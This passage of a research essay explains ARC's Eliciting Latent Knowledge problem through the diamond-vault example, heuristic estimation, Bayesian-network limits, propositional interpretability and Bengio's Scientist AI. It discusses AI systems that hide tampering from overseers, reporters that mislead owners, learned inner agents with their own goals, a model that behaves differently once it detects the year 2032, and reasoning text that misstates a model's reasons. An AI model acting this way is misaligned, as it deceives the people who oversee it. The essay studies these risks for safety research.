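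The two sides of the inequality differ by exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y)\big)$$

where *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) is the true posterior that the forecaster and decoder imply. The encoder's guess is the belief that the system actually works with, and it equals the true posterior only if this gap is zero.

Suppose the forecaster in the vault example has correctly inferred the probabilities for the unusual action *a*\* from other plans. The encoder was trained almost entirely on routine runs and treats *a*\* like the routine action *a*₀. When a diamond appears on the screen after *a*\*, the forecaster and decoder together imply a 95% probability of theft, but the encoder gives 0.01%. The gap is then about 2.98. If *a*\* makes up one training case in a million, the mistake adds only about 0.000003 to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. Different parts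 of the predictor therefore continue to imply different probabilities that the diamond was stolen.

ARC trains its reporter on states drawn from the encoder. Before the vault acts, however, there is no real second video to encode, and ARC's pseudocode for checking a reporter's consistency uses states from the forecaster. For *a*\*, the diamond is gone in about 95% of those states, so comparing the two parts would expose the encoder's mistake. The comparison isn't reliable in general, because the penalty also pulls the forecaster towards the encoder. Both might end up representing *a*\* as protecting the diamond, since that predicts the same picture.

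### Beliefs for limited reasoners

Exact Bayesian inference assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Given a 2,048-bit product of two primes, a logically omniscient reasoner is certain of the last decimal digit of the smaller prime, so it gives that digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0. Anyone else would sensibly give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of about 25% each, because large primes end in those digits about equally often.

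A useful definition of what a system knows has to allow for some computation and set a limit on it. Without a limit, the system knows everything that its network implies, including the code to the vault's door. If no computation is allowed, the system knows only what it has stored explicitly, and it may not know that 6,000 is greater than 17 until somebody asks.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, define good beliefs for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be true, and they treat the share's price as the statement's probability. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They prove that a computer program can set such prices. If a fast program can recognize a series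 of true statements, the prices of those statements eventually approach one dollar, even if the proofs take far longer to find. However, the pricing program is much too slow to use, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. The prices can be badly wrong about any single question for a long time, so the theory gives an owner no way to check a particular predictor's belief about a particular diamond.

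Another approach is to measure how much information someone with limited means can get out of data. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) fix a set 𝒱 of allowed prediction methods and define the usable information that *X* carries about *Y* as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average penalty that any allowed method can achieve when predicting *Y* without seeing *X*, and the second is the lowest after seeing *X*. Claude Shannon's standard measure sets no limit on computation, so by that measure the product *N* carries all of the roughly two bits of information about the last digit of the smaller prime. It presumably carries almost none for any practical set of methods.

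Processing data cannot add Shannon information, but it can make information usable. When a predictor infers a theft from footage, a simple linear probe may detect the theft from the predictor's activations even though it could not do so from the pixels. This is close to what ELK needs. But the amount of usable information depends on the probe, and a powerful enough probe may infer the theft itself instead of reading the predictor's inference, a problem it shares with the most flexible alignment maps.

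*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into structure that a computationally limited observer can learn, called epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and randomness that it can't predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among the models that the observer has the computing power to use. A rough way to measure it is to train a network on the data and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks purely random to an observer without the key, even though a short program produces it.

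The total Shannon information in two things is the same whichever we learn first. But the order matters for an observer with limited computing power, who can easily multiply two large primes but may be unable to recover them from their product.

An observer with limited computing power may even learn more structure than the process that produced the data contains. Finzi and colleagues give the Game of Life as an example. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell and needs only the rules, while a limited observer does better to learn what kinds of objects appear and how they move. The predictor in ARC's version of the game can track every cell, but one with too little computing power to do so would have a reason to represent gliders, which people also recognize. Limits on computation might therefore make some translations easier. Measuring epiplexity can't confirm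 this for a given predictor, because epiplexity is only the amount of structure an observer learns. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure whether that structure is relevant to any particular task.

### How much can a translator cost?

Even if the predictor has worked out everything relevant, the direct translator still has to turn the result into an answer. Soon after ARC's report appeared, readers on AI safety forums asked whether this could take unlimited computation. If it could, any training process with finite computation might fail to find the direct translator, and ELK would have no general solution.

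ARC's side replied that the translator's computation can grow without limit and still stay small relative to the predictor's. If a translator always needs 0.1% of the predictor's computation, training the two together is never much harder than training the predictor alone, however large the predictor gets. ARC also counts something as knowledge only if the predictor uses it to lower its loss. Under that definition, there is some hope that the translator needs at most as much computation as the predictor, plus an amount that depends on how complex the human's concepts are.

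Critics objected that this leaves out questions that people care about. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would then have to do that calculation, which is trivial here but could be very long for other questions. ARC's definition avoids the problem by not counting such answers as knowledge. But an owner wants to hear about anything important the predictor could easily work out, even if its forecasts don't depend on it.

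One suggestion in the debate was to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. For a given question, consider every program that always answers correctly, starting from what the predictor has already worked out. The question's score is the lowest value, among these programs, of

$$\text{program length}+\log_2(\text{running time})$$

A program of 6 units that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. The lower the score, the closer the system is to knowing the answer. If people can break a question down into simpler ones that the predictor has already answered, the question's score is at most the combined score of those steps. But there is always a harder question, so this puts no limit on the score of a reporter that must answer all of them. The vault's owner has only a few questions, and the score for answering a fixed list is finite.

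A program with a finite score may still take far too long to run, because the score includes only the logarithm of its running time. A 100-unit program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps scores 200, whereas a 300-unit program that finishes in 8 steps scores 303. The first has the better, lower score, even though no computer could practically finish running it. For a practical definition of knowledge, the owner would have to limit running time separately, which is closer to what ARC's computation-time penalty does.

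### Estimating without exact inference

When exact inference is infeasible, a reasoner must estimate probabilities another way. ARC has worked on this problem since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which builds on mathematicians' frequent practice of assuming that two quantities are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. Under the routine action *a*₀, for example, robbery has probability 0.1 and tampering has probability 0.0001. A reasoner who assumes they are unrelated estimates the probability of both happening as 0.00001. If the reasoner then learns that only robbers tamper with the camera, the estimate rises to 0.0001.

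The 2022 paper calls a procedure of this kind a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, this guess can change when further arguments are added. The paper lists conditions that the guesses should satisfy to be consistent with one another. Its main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments we recognize as good without accepting spurious ones. The paper credits Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially this form in 2012. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that Tao used it to explain why the ABC conjecture in number theory is probably true, and that other researchers have used similar methods to estimate how often certain patterns occur in the Game of Life.

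By 2025, ARC had a concrete standard for such estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that it should always be possible to estimate a neural network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. For rare events, the estimate could be far more accurate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ random trials. Someone who knows the events are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

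The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. It must also be "mechanistic", which ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that the network behaves similarly on inputs the estimator has examined and inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ until it received an explanation of why the other inputs should give the same result. ARC wants this caution because a model might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

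ARC expects the explanations to be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, and possibly as long. Such explanations avoid translating the network into human concepts, but the owner still needs something that recognizes a catastrophe. ARC proposes having a separate AI system judge each output, and acknowledges that a smarter model could fool this judge. In the vault example, an estimator could calculate how often the judge would report a theft. This would help only if a fake picture couldn't deceive the judge, so the original problem remains.

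A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag a theft without having to identify it as one. If the owner had an explanation of why the screen normally shows a diamond, the system could flag any plan for which the diamond appears for a different reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of ARC's researchers, reports that nobody has stated this idea as a precise conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explanations.

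### Random networks and trained networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. Its algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, without running any inputs through it. The algorithm starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes that summary. The summary consists of averages, correlations and, for more accuracy, higher-order terms that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

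For networks with a fixed number of layers, each *n* units wide, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm can reach a given accuracy with about *n* times less computation than sampling. The proof requires *n* to be large, the accuracy to be high and the network's activation functions to be polynomials. In experiments with a more common activation function and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

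They also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. For events with a probability of around two in a million, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would nearly always include no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

These are forward calculations, from inputs to outputs, whereas a posterior requires reasoning back from an observation. Good forward estimates could still help, because a posterior is a ratio of two forward probabilities. Here it is the probability of a theft with a diamond on the screen, divided by the probability of a diamond on the screen. When the observation is rare, sampling may give zero for both. If an estimator got each to within 30%, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9. That might be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-nine-thousand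 chance of theft from a large one. Such an estimator would not help with the 2,048-bit number, since no one expects a general estimator to break encryption. Using the ratio for the vault would also require a formula for "theft" in terms of the predictor's activations, which the direct translator is supposed to supply.

Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of very small trained models, including one with 432 parameters. For most of the larger models in the collection, ARC would consider just matching random sampling a major research breakthrough. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes experiments on language models with one to four layers, and argues that examining a model's internals is more promising than testing it from outside. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

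In the worst case, no feasible analysis of a trained network would reveal its structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no fast method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that finding the explanation this way need not take much more computation than training. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would justify even doubling the computation used for training.

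In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one critic called for a more modest programme instead of such a general theory. It would test and improve the assumptions people make when they analyse a model statistically. The reply described this as probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. His announcement, *Returning to ARC*, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people at the work. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

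## What knowledge does a fixed set of nodes and arrows leave out?

Neither faster estimation nor more computing power would help a predictor whose network has no node for the fact in question. This limit is easy to exaggerate, though, because a Bayesian network can represent any joint distribution over finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Such a network can be built by putting the variables in any order and drawing an arrow from each variable to every later one. It has no missing arrows, so it encodes no independence assumptions and its tables need as many numbers as the full joint table. With thirty yes/no variables, that is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ = 1,073,741,823 numbers.

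A fixed network can hold any probabilities over its own variables, but it may not express the pattern that makes them simple. Suppose a vault has thirty switches and its door opens when an odd number of them are on. The rule takes one sentence to state, but a node for the door with thirty parents needs a table of over a billion rows. Adding 28 intermediate nodes that track whether the count so far is odd reduces the total to 116 rows, four for each new node and four for the door. But a person or a learning process has to come up with those nodes.

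### Arrows that matter only sometimes

In the five-node vault, an arrow runs from the diamond to the video because the picture normally depends on whether the diamond is there. Once someone has tampered with the camera, the screen shows a diamond whether or not the diamond is there. This may be the most important thing to know about the vault, but the arrows don't show it. It appears only in the video's probability table, where the probability that the screen shows a diamond is 1 in both rows with tampering.

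Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, defined this kind of independence formally. In the simplest case, *X* and *Y* are independent in the context *c* if

$$P(X\mid Y,c)=P(X\mid c)$$

for that one value *c*, whatever happens for other values. An ordinary network can express independence only if it holds for every value of the variables that one conditions on.

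Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a yes/no variable with three yes/no parents. An ordinary table needs eight distributions, one for each combination of the parents' values. If the other two parents make no difference when the first is true, five are enough. Boutilier and colleagues store these distributions in a tree that branches on the first parent, and on the others only where they matter. In the vault example, the tree for camera tampering needs three entries instead of four, because without a robbery the probability of tampering is zero for either action.

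To find out what is independent in a given context, we can delete the arrows that have no effect there and apply the standard independence test to the remaining graph. This method provably never reports a false independence, and no method restricted to the same structural information could find more. When the context is tampering, we delete the arrow from the diamond to the video, and the test then shows that the video carries no information about the diamond.

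Trees can't represent every pattern compactly. For the door with thirty switches, each switch matters whatever the positions of the others, so the tree would have as many entries as the full table. Boutilier and colleagues note that even the best tree can be exponentially larger than a description in logical formulas. They chose trees because experts can fill them in naturally and programs can search them quickly.

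### How many diamonds are there?

Each node in a Bayesian network concerns something that was listed in advance. Christiano and colleagues point out that a more complex Bayesian network can describe a situation where there may be more than one diamond. But that network still has a fixed size, so it can represent only a limited number of diamonds. Suppose the number of robbers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of two. A network with nodes for three robbers then has too few nodes about 14% of the time.

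Milch and colleagues addressed the limits of a fixed set of nodes and arrows in 2005 with Bayesian Logic (BLOG), a language for writing probabilistic models. As *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) explains, BLOG drops the common assumptions that we know all the objects in advance and that different names always refer to different objects. A BLOG model is a procedure for generating possible worlds. It might draw the number of balls in an urn from a Poisson distribution with an average of six, create that many balls, and then give each one a colour. An object's properties can depend on objects created earlier.

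BLOG is an early example of probabilistic programming, in which a model is a computer program that makes random choices. Each run produces one possible world, and different runs can produce worlds with different numbers of objects. A programmer can also write a general rule once, such as that each robber wears gloves with probability 0.8, and the program applies it to however many robbers a run produces. A Bayesian network would need a separate table for each robber.

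Uncertainty about which object is which matters a great deal in the vault, because a thief may swap the diamond for a fake. Suppose the vault contains either one stone or two, with equal probability, and that each of two pictures shows one of the stones at random. Before we look at the pictures, the probability that they show the same stone is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both pictures turn out to show a stone with a small flaw, which one stone in ten has. The possibilities then have these weights:

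| What the pictures show | If flaws are independent | If the second stone is a copy of the first |
|---|---|---|
| The only stone, twice | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One of two stones, twice | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Two different stones | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Probability that it is the same stone | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The matching flaw is good evidence that nobody has swapped the stone if flaws are independent, but it is no evidence if the second stone is a deliberate copy. A generative procedure represents this difference in one line by making the second stone's appearance depend on the first's.

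*Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) points out that one can't ask about a particular unknown object, only whether some object, or every object, has a property. An owner could ask whether any robber has a key, but a question about "the third robber" would make little sense, because nothing connects that label to the same person in different possible worlds.

These languages make inference harder. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, reported that general inference methods for them were far less efficient than those for more restricted models, and sped up inference considerably with a new sampling algorithm. Some later languages still lack full support for objects that aren't known in advance. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) gives the example of a system that monitors a road for speeding drivers without knowing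 beforehand which cars or drivers exist. One can write such a model in the paper's language, but the language's formal definition doesn't yet give it a meaning.

*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) applies general rules to all the objects that the knowledge base names and to only a few generic extra names, which stand for objects nobody has listed. The number of extra names depends on how deeply the rules nest phrases such as "for every" and "there is". For example, a rule about every robber and every door nests two such phrases, so it needs two extra names, however many robbers and doors there are.

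### No last time step

A fixed network built for a year of footage has no node for the day after that year ends. Dynamic Bayesian networks solve this with one set of tables for the first step and another that is reused for each transition to the next step. The hidden Markov models in the belief-state experiments are the simplest kind of dynamic Bayesian network. Suppose the diamond has a 0.1% chance of being stolen on any given day and never returns. That one number is enough to calculate the probability that the diamond is still there after any number of days. After 1,000 days, it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%.

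A network built from a template has bounded memory if each step has finitely many variables with finitely many values. For instance, it can't keep an exact count of the people inside the vault if there is no upper limit on how many may enter. A probabilistic program can keep that count because its variables may be whole numbers of any size or lists of any length.

### Models that a system builds while it runs

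The tables in a dynamic network stay the same, but a system may learn as it runs. A fixed network can still represent simple learning. Suppose the predictor doesn't know how often a new gang tampers with cameras, and at first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the gang has tampered with cameras in nine of its ten robberies, the probability that it will do so in the next is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. The network needs one node for the gang's rate, with an arrow to each robbery. Each robbery then changes the probabilities the predictor gives to the possible rates, but not the network's tables.

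Agarwal's transformers worked out a hidden pairing of ten items from their input without further training, which is evidence that trained networks can learn this way. But the experimenters knew every possible pairing in advance, so a Bayesian network with a single node for the pairing describes the task completely.

Christiano and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the predictor learns how to learn. Gradient descent may produce a predictor that builds a new, faster model of some important part of the world whenever it needs one, because that gives the best forecasts. In the vault, the predictor might be given a week of footage of an unfamiliar gang and build a model of the gang's methods from variables that no one, including the predictor, had used before. This inner model would exist only in the predictor's activations while the predictor was running.

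The inner model may then have latent knowledge of its own. It might have inferred that the gang always rigs the camera before a theft, but output only a forecast that the picture will look normal. The rest of the predictor may contain little more than instructions for building models and using their forecasts. A reporter that translated those instructions perfectly could still miss the theft, because it learned to translate during training, before the inner model's variables existed.

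We could make the network fixed again by adding one node whose value is the inner model itself, which could be any program up to some length. With programs of up to 1,000 bits, this node would have about 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible values. The network would then contain everything the predictor could learn, but a direct translator would need either a description of how each of those programs represents a diamond or a general method for finding diamonds in unfamiliar programs, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

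ARC had what it called a rough hope for cases where the predictor learns to run another model inside itself. ARC would use imitative generalization and apply a solution to ELK again to the inner model. But this would require training a second reporter, and an inner model may last for only one forecast, so people might have no time to label examples for it. A single reporter would therefore have to handle inner models in general, including ones it had never seen.

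Learned processes can also have goals. Christiano's interest in ontology identification began with this more ominous case, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with its own aims. He hoped to learn what the agent knew without training the agent itself. But if the agent cares about something that is simple in its own model, such as what the camera records, people could adopt that model and still be unable to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous, because they couldn't find the things they themselves cared about in it.

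In 2021, Christiano and colleagues tentatively divided ELK into two main difficulties, ontology identification and learned optimization, which covers these inner processes. They did not think anyone could separate the two precisely, and they distrusted research that worked on one by assuming the other was solved. They also did not know whether ontology identification, the subject of almost all their counterexamples, was 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. If it was 5%, the Bayesian network models only a small part of the problem well.

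### Knowing how without knowing that

A system can also forecast or act well through skill. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but even a computer can't work out perfect play from them. Strong programs use large neural networks, trained on many games, to judge positions and suggest moves. Everything such a network gets right follows from the rules, but having the rules is not enough to play well. Similarly, the paper notes that a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still relies on fast, intuitive approximations in daily life, and may be unable to put them into words.

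Some skills contain no fact that a reporter could translate. Suppose a thief can fool the vault's camera by looping old footage, which nearly always makes the camera's clock skip. The predictor may have learned only to repeat the last picture whenever the clock skips. This habit improves its forecasts, but it is not obvious what the predictor believes. The feature that detects the skip might mean "the clock has skipped", "the last picture will appear again" or "someone has tampered with the camera".

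Say that the clock skips in 99% of cases with tampering and in 0.1% of cases without it. With the vault's earlier numbers, a skip then has very different implications for the two actions:

| | Routine action *a*₀ | Unusual action *a*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of tampering before the skip | 0.0001 | 0.9405 |
| Probability of tampering after the skip | 0.09 | 0.9999 |

A predictor that only repeats the last picture does not need either figure in the bottom row. If the last picture showed a diamond, repeating it is usually right after either action, because tampering keeps a diamond on the screen, and without tampering the real diamond is usually still there. A developer could calculate both probabilities of tampering from records of many runs, but the predictor itself might contain nothing that corresponds to them. Vafa and colleagues trained networks that forecast orbits but did not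 apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks, which suggests that training can produce habits of this kind.

ARC's criteria for knowledge don't clearly settle whether a predictor that uses the skipped clock knows about tampering. The skip correlates with tampering, and the correlation improves the forecasts, as the criteria require. But after the action *a*₀, most skips are false alarms. If the predictor responds to a skip in the same way after both actions, we can't say that it knows about tampering after one and merely has a habit after the other.

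Other skills determine what a system thinks about. In ARC's example of a camera with a hundred weaknesses, an operator and an observer have the same network, but only the operator has thought of weakness number 9. Christiano and colleagues admit that such considerations don't generally correspond to nodes and that there can be exponentially many of them, but they keep the network model for simplicity. A predictor's ability to find the right weakness quickly may also depend on how it searches, which isn't recorded in a network's probability tables.

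Agents trained only to earn reward may have even more knowledge that a fixed set of nodes and arrows leaves out, because their training doesn't require them to forecast anything. For example, an agent might have learned to lock a door when it hears a certain sound, without separately estimating whether a robber is coming. ARC chose a predictor because it is the cleanest case, and claims that its statement of the problem applies almost word for word to agents trained on reward, provided they have acquired some knowledge that helps them in training. But that statement doesn't provide a way to find the knowledge.

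### Beliefs as attitudes to propositions

Philosophers usually describe belief in terms of propositions rather than nodes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the diamond is in the vault. Believing it, wanting it to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument are different attitudes to the same proposition. Credence is degree of belief, so a node's posterior probability is a credence in a simple proposition.

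Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. The vault owner's log might contain the entry "Judgement, credence 0.95: the diamond is gone". A complete log is usually impossible, because anyone who believes one thing is in some sense committed to endlessly many others. For example, someone who believes the diamond is gone is also committed to the claim that either the diamond is gone or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or those that matter most.

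Propositions can combine a limited stock of concepts in unlimited ways, unlike a fixed list of nodes. The concepts of killing and of humans are both active in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", so a list of active concepts would not show which one a system represents. The system's attitude toward a proposition also matters. A vault's predictor may represent a theft because it expects one, or because it is working out what would happen under a plan that it then finds to be safe. A probe that detects only the idea of theft would raise the alarm in both cases.

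Current methods recover only parts of such a log. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units, which other researchers trained on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Only about 100 units are active at once, and just under half of all units seem to have a recognizable meaning. Most of these stand for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. No list of units could cover every proposition. One unit is active when the model flatters its user, but a model can flatter without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers thinks this unit may reflect a disposition, so it would be a mistake to read it as a belief.

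Propositional probes do better at combining concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find the names in a text, another to find the countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." But the researchers had to choose the kinds of thing and the relation between them in advance. Models that reason in sentences before they answer avoid this restriction. However, Chalmers cites evidence that these sentences often misstate the model's reasons, and they are likely to leave out a good deal.

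One objection to the programme is that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs. Chalmers replies that researchers can instead study generalized attitudes, a broader notion that would also cover a mouse's mental map of a place or a thermostat's representation of the temperature. This avoids the argument about minds and allows for contents that don't have the structure of sentences. But if a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, the predictor that responds to a skipped clock surely does too, and the owner still doesn't know which proposition its state represents. Chalmers notes that theories that determine a state's meaning from how a system uses it tend to leave many such questions open.

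What a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, people on a distant planet use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical makeup, so their word refers to that liquid. If the vault's pedestal held a piece of glass throughout training, the predictor's state for "diamond" might refer to glass, and examining the predictor's internals alone would not reveal this. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can include facts about the environment, or usually make do with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". A description may not be enough for the vault, because "the sparkling stone on the pedestal" would fit a good fake equally well.

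The approach also doesn't provide the translation that the owner needs. Chalmers accepts that our language may be unable to express some propositions and that a log might need new notation for them. Entries in notation unfamiliar to the owner would recreate the ontology mismatch. Chalmers's proposal is therefore better seen as an account of what a successful reporter would deliver than as a way to train one, and he expects the work to take decades.

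### A system built from explicit hypotheses

Developers could try to build a predictor whose beliefs are explicit from the start, rather than interpret whatever training produces. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data. Each theory would be a causal model whose variables are statements in ordinary or formal language. The system's inference machine would then use these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

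The system does not commit itself to a single network. It weighs each theory by how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can state it, with every extra bit of length halving the theory's initial weight. The probability of an answer is the average over all theories *T*:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, data})=\sum_T P(T\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},T)$$

The vault shows why the average matters. The five-node theory and the theory of a well-locked vault both give a diamond on the screen a probability of 0.9905 after *a*\*, so the video can't be used to choose between them. Suppose nothing else in the data distinguishes them, and the well-locked theory is three bits shorter. It then has eight times the weight of the five-node theory. When the screen shows a diamond, the probability of theft is 1/9 × 0.95, or about 11%, and an owner who accepts at most a 1%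 risk of theft would reject the plan. A system trained in the usual way could put all its weight on the well-locked theory and report no risk.

The result depends heavily on how the system measures a theory's length. If the well-locked theory were ten bits shorter, the five-node theory would have a weight of 1/1025. The probability of theft would fall to about 0.09%, and the owner would accept the plan. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of language for theories as an important open question.

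The Scientist AI proposal also offers an answer to ELK. A system trained on text learns what people write, which may be false. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote *X*" as an observation, and *X* itself as one possible cause of it, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. In the vault example, "the screen shows a diamond" would be the observation, and the diamond being there would be one possible cause. The owner could then ask directly for the probability that the diamond is there. This structure is the same as that of the five-node network, except that the variables have readable labels.

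A readable label can still be wrong. In some theories, the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" might actually mean "*D* or *K*", which is also true after tampering. For footage of *a*₀, such a theory predicts the screen at least as well as one that gives the sentence its correct meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect that a preference for short theories, together with data from changed conditions, will distinguish the two meanings. Records of people who opened a vault and found it empty would help. But if nobody has ever recorded a certain kind of tampering, the system would have to extend the meaning to it correctly without such evidence.

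The theories themselves could also contain opaque parts. Bengio and colleagues allow a theory to include the parameters of a specialized machine-learning model as a last resort, and expect this to be rare because such theories are long. But if some part of the world has no short explanation, a theory that includes such a model may give the best forecasts, and the model's beliefs would need to be elicited like any other predictor's. The inference machine is also a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues concede that most of its individual answers will remain uninterpretable, although users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

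Critics on AI safety forums doubt that averaging over weighted theories adds much, because training several models from different random starting points already resembles drawing a few theories at random according to their weights. Ten such draws would almost certainly miss a theory with a weight of 1/1025, so in principle the full average could catch dangers that a small group of models would not. But a system that took such unlikely theories seriously would also have to consider the theory that any plan people can't understand is harmful, and might then block every plan worth asking about. Defenders answer that developers could adjust the threshold to the situation, which helps only if theories that identify real dangers tend to have more weight than overly cautious ones.

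The system did not exist in 2025. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for small neural networks to produce. More computation should bring the answers closer to the correct average, but no feasible amount guarantees that the system has found every good theory. In the meantime, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model to propose explanations and estimate the risks of another system's actions. That version would keep much of the language model's opacity, which the long-term plan is meant to avoid.

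### What carries over to other kinds of predictor

Christiano and colleagues claim that their arguments apply directly to richer probabilistic models. This seems right for their counterexamples. A fixed Bayesian network is a special case of a probabilistic program, so a training method that fails for some fixed network also fails as a method for all programs. The definitions of the two reporters also still apply. A direct translator adds up the predictor's probabilities over all the states that correspond to a human answer, and each state can be a whole world with its own number of robbers. A human simulator still needs only the videos, the action and the human's model.

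ARC's proposals for favouring the direct translator depend more on the kind of model. One of them penalises translators that work with many predictors. In a Bayesian network, the direct translator reads particular nodes, such as numbers 38 and 187, so it works with very few predictors. In a probabilistic program, the diamond may be the fourth object in one possible world and the ninth in another, so the translator has to search each world for something that fits the description. A general search procedure might work with many predictors, and the penalty would then favour the direct translator less.

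ARC is more cautious about predictors that do not reason with probabilities, although it expects the basic idea to apply to a very wide range of them. Its use of "inference" includes deduction from premises in formal logic, and a reporter can translate the conclusion of a predictor that deduces "the diamond is gone". The doubtful cases are predictors that rely on habits such as repeating the last picture. A human simulator works as well for them as for any other predictor, since it uses only the forecast, but a direct translator may have no posterior or list of conclusions to translate.

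ARC's argument needs both reporters, because a training method fails only if the reporter gives a bad answer when the predictor knew a better one. ARC's criteria for knowledge don't mention networks, so a counterexample is still possible whenever some feature clearly tracks the theft and improves the forecast. If no feature does, the reporter can tell the owner that a stolen diamond is safe and still fully meet ARC's standard, because it isn't concealing anything.
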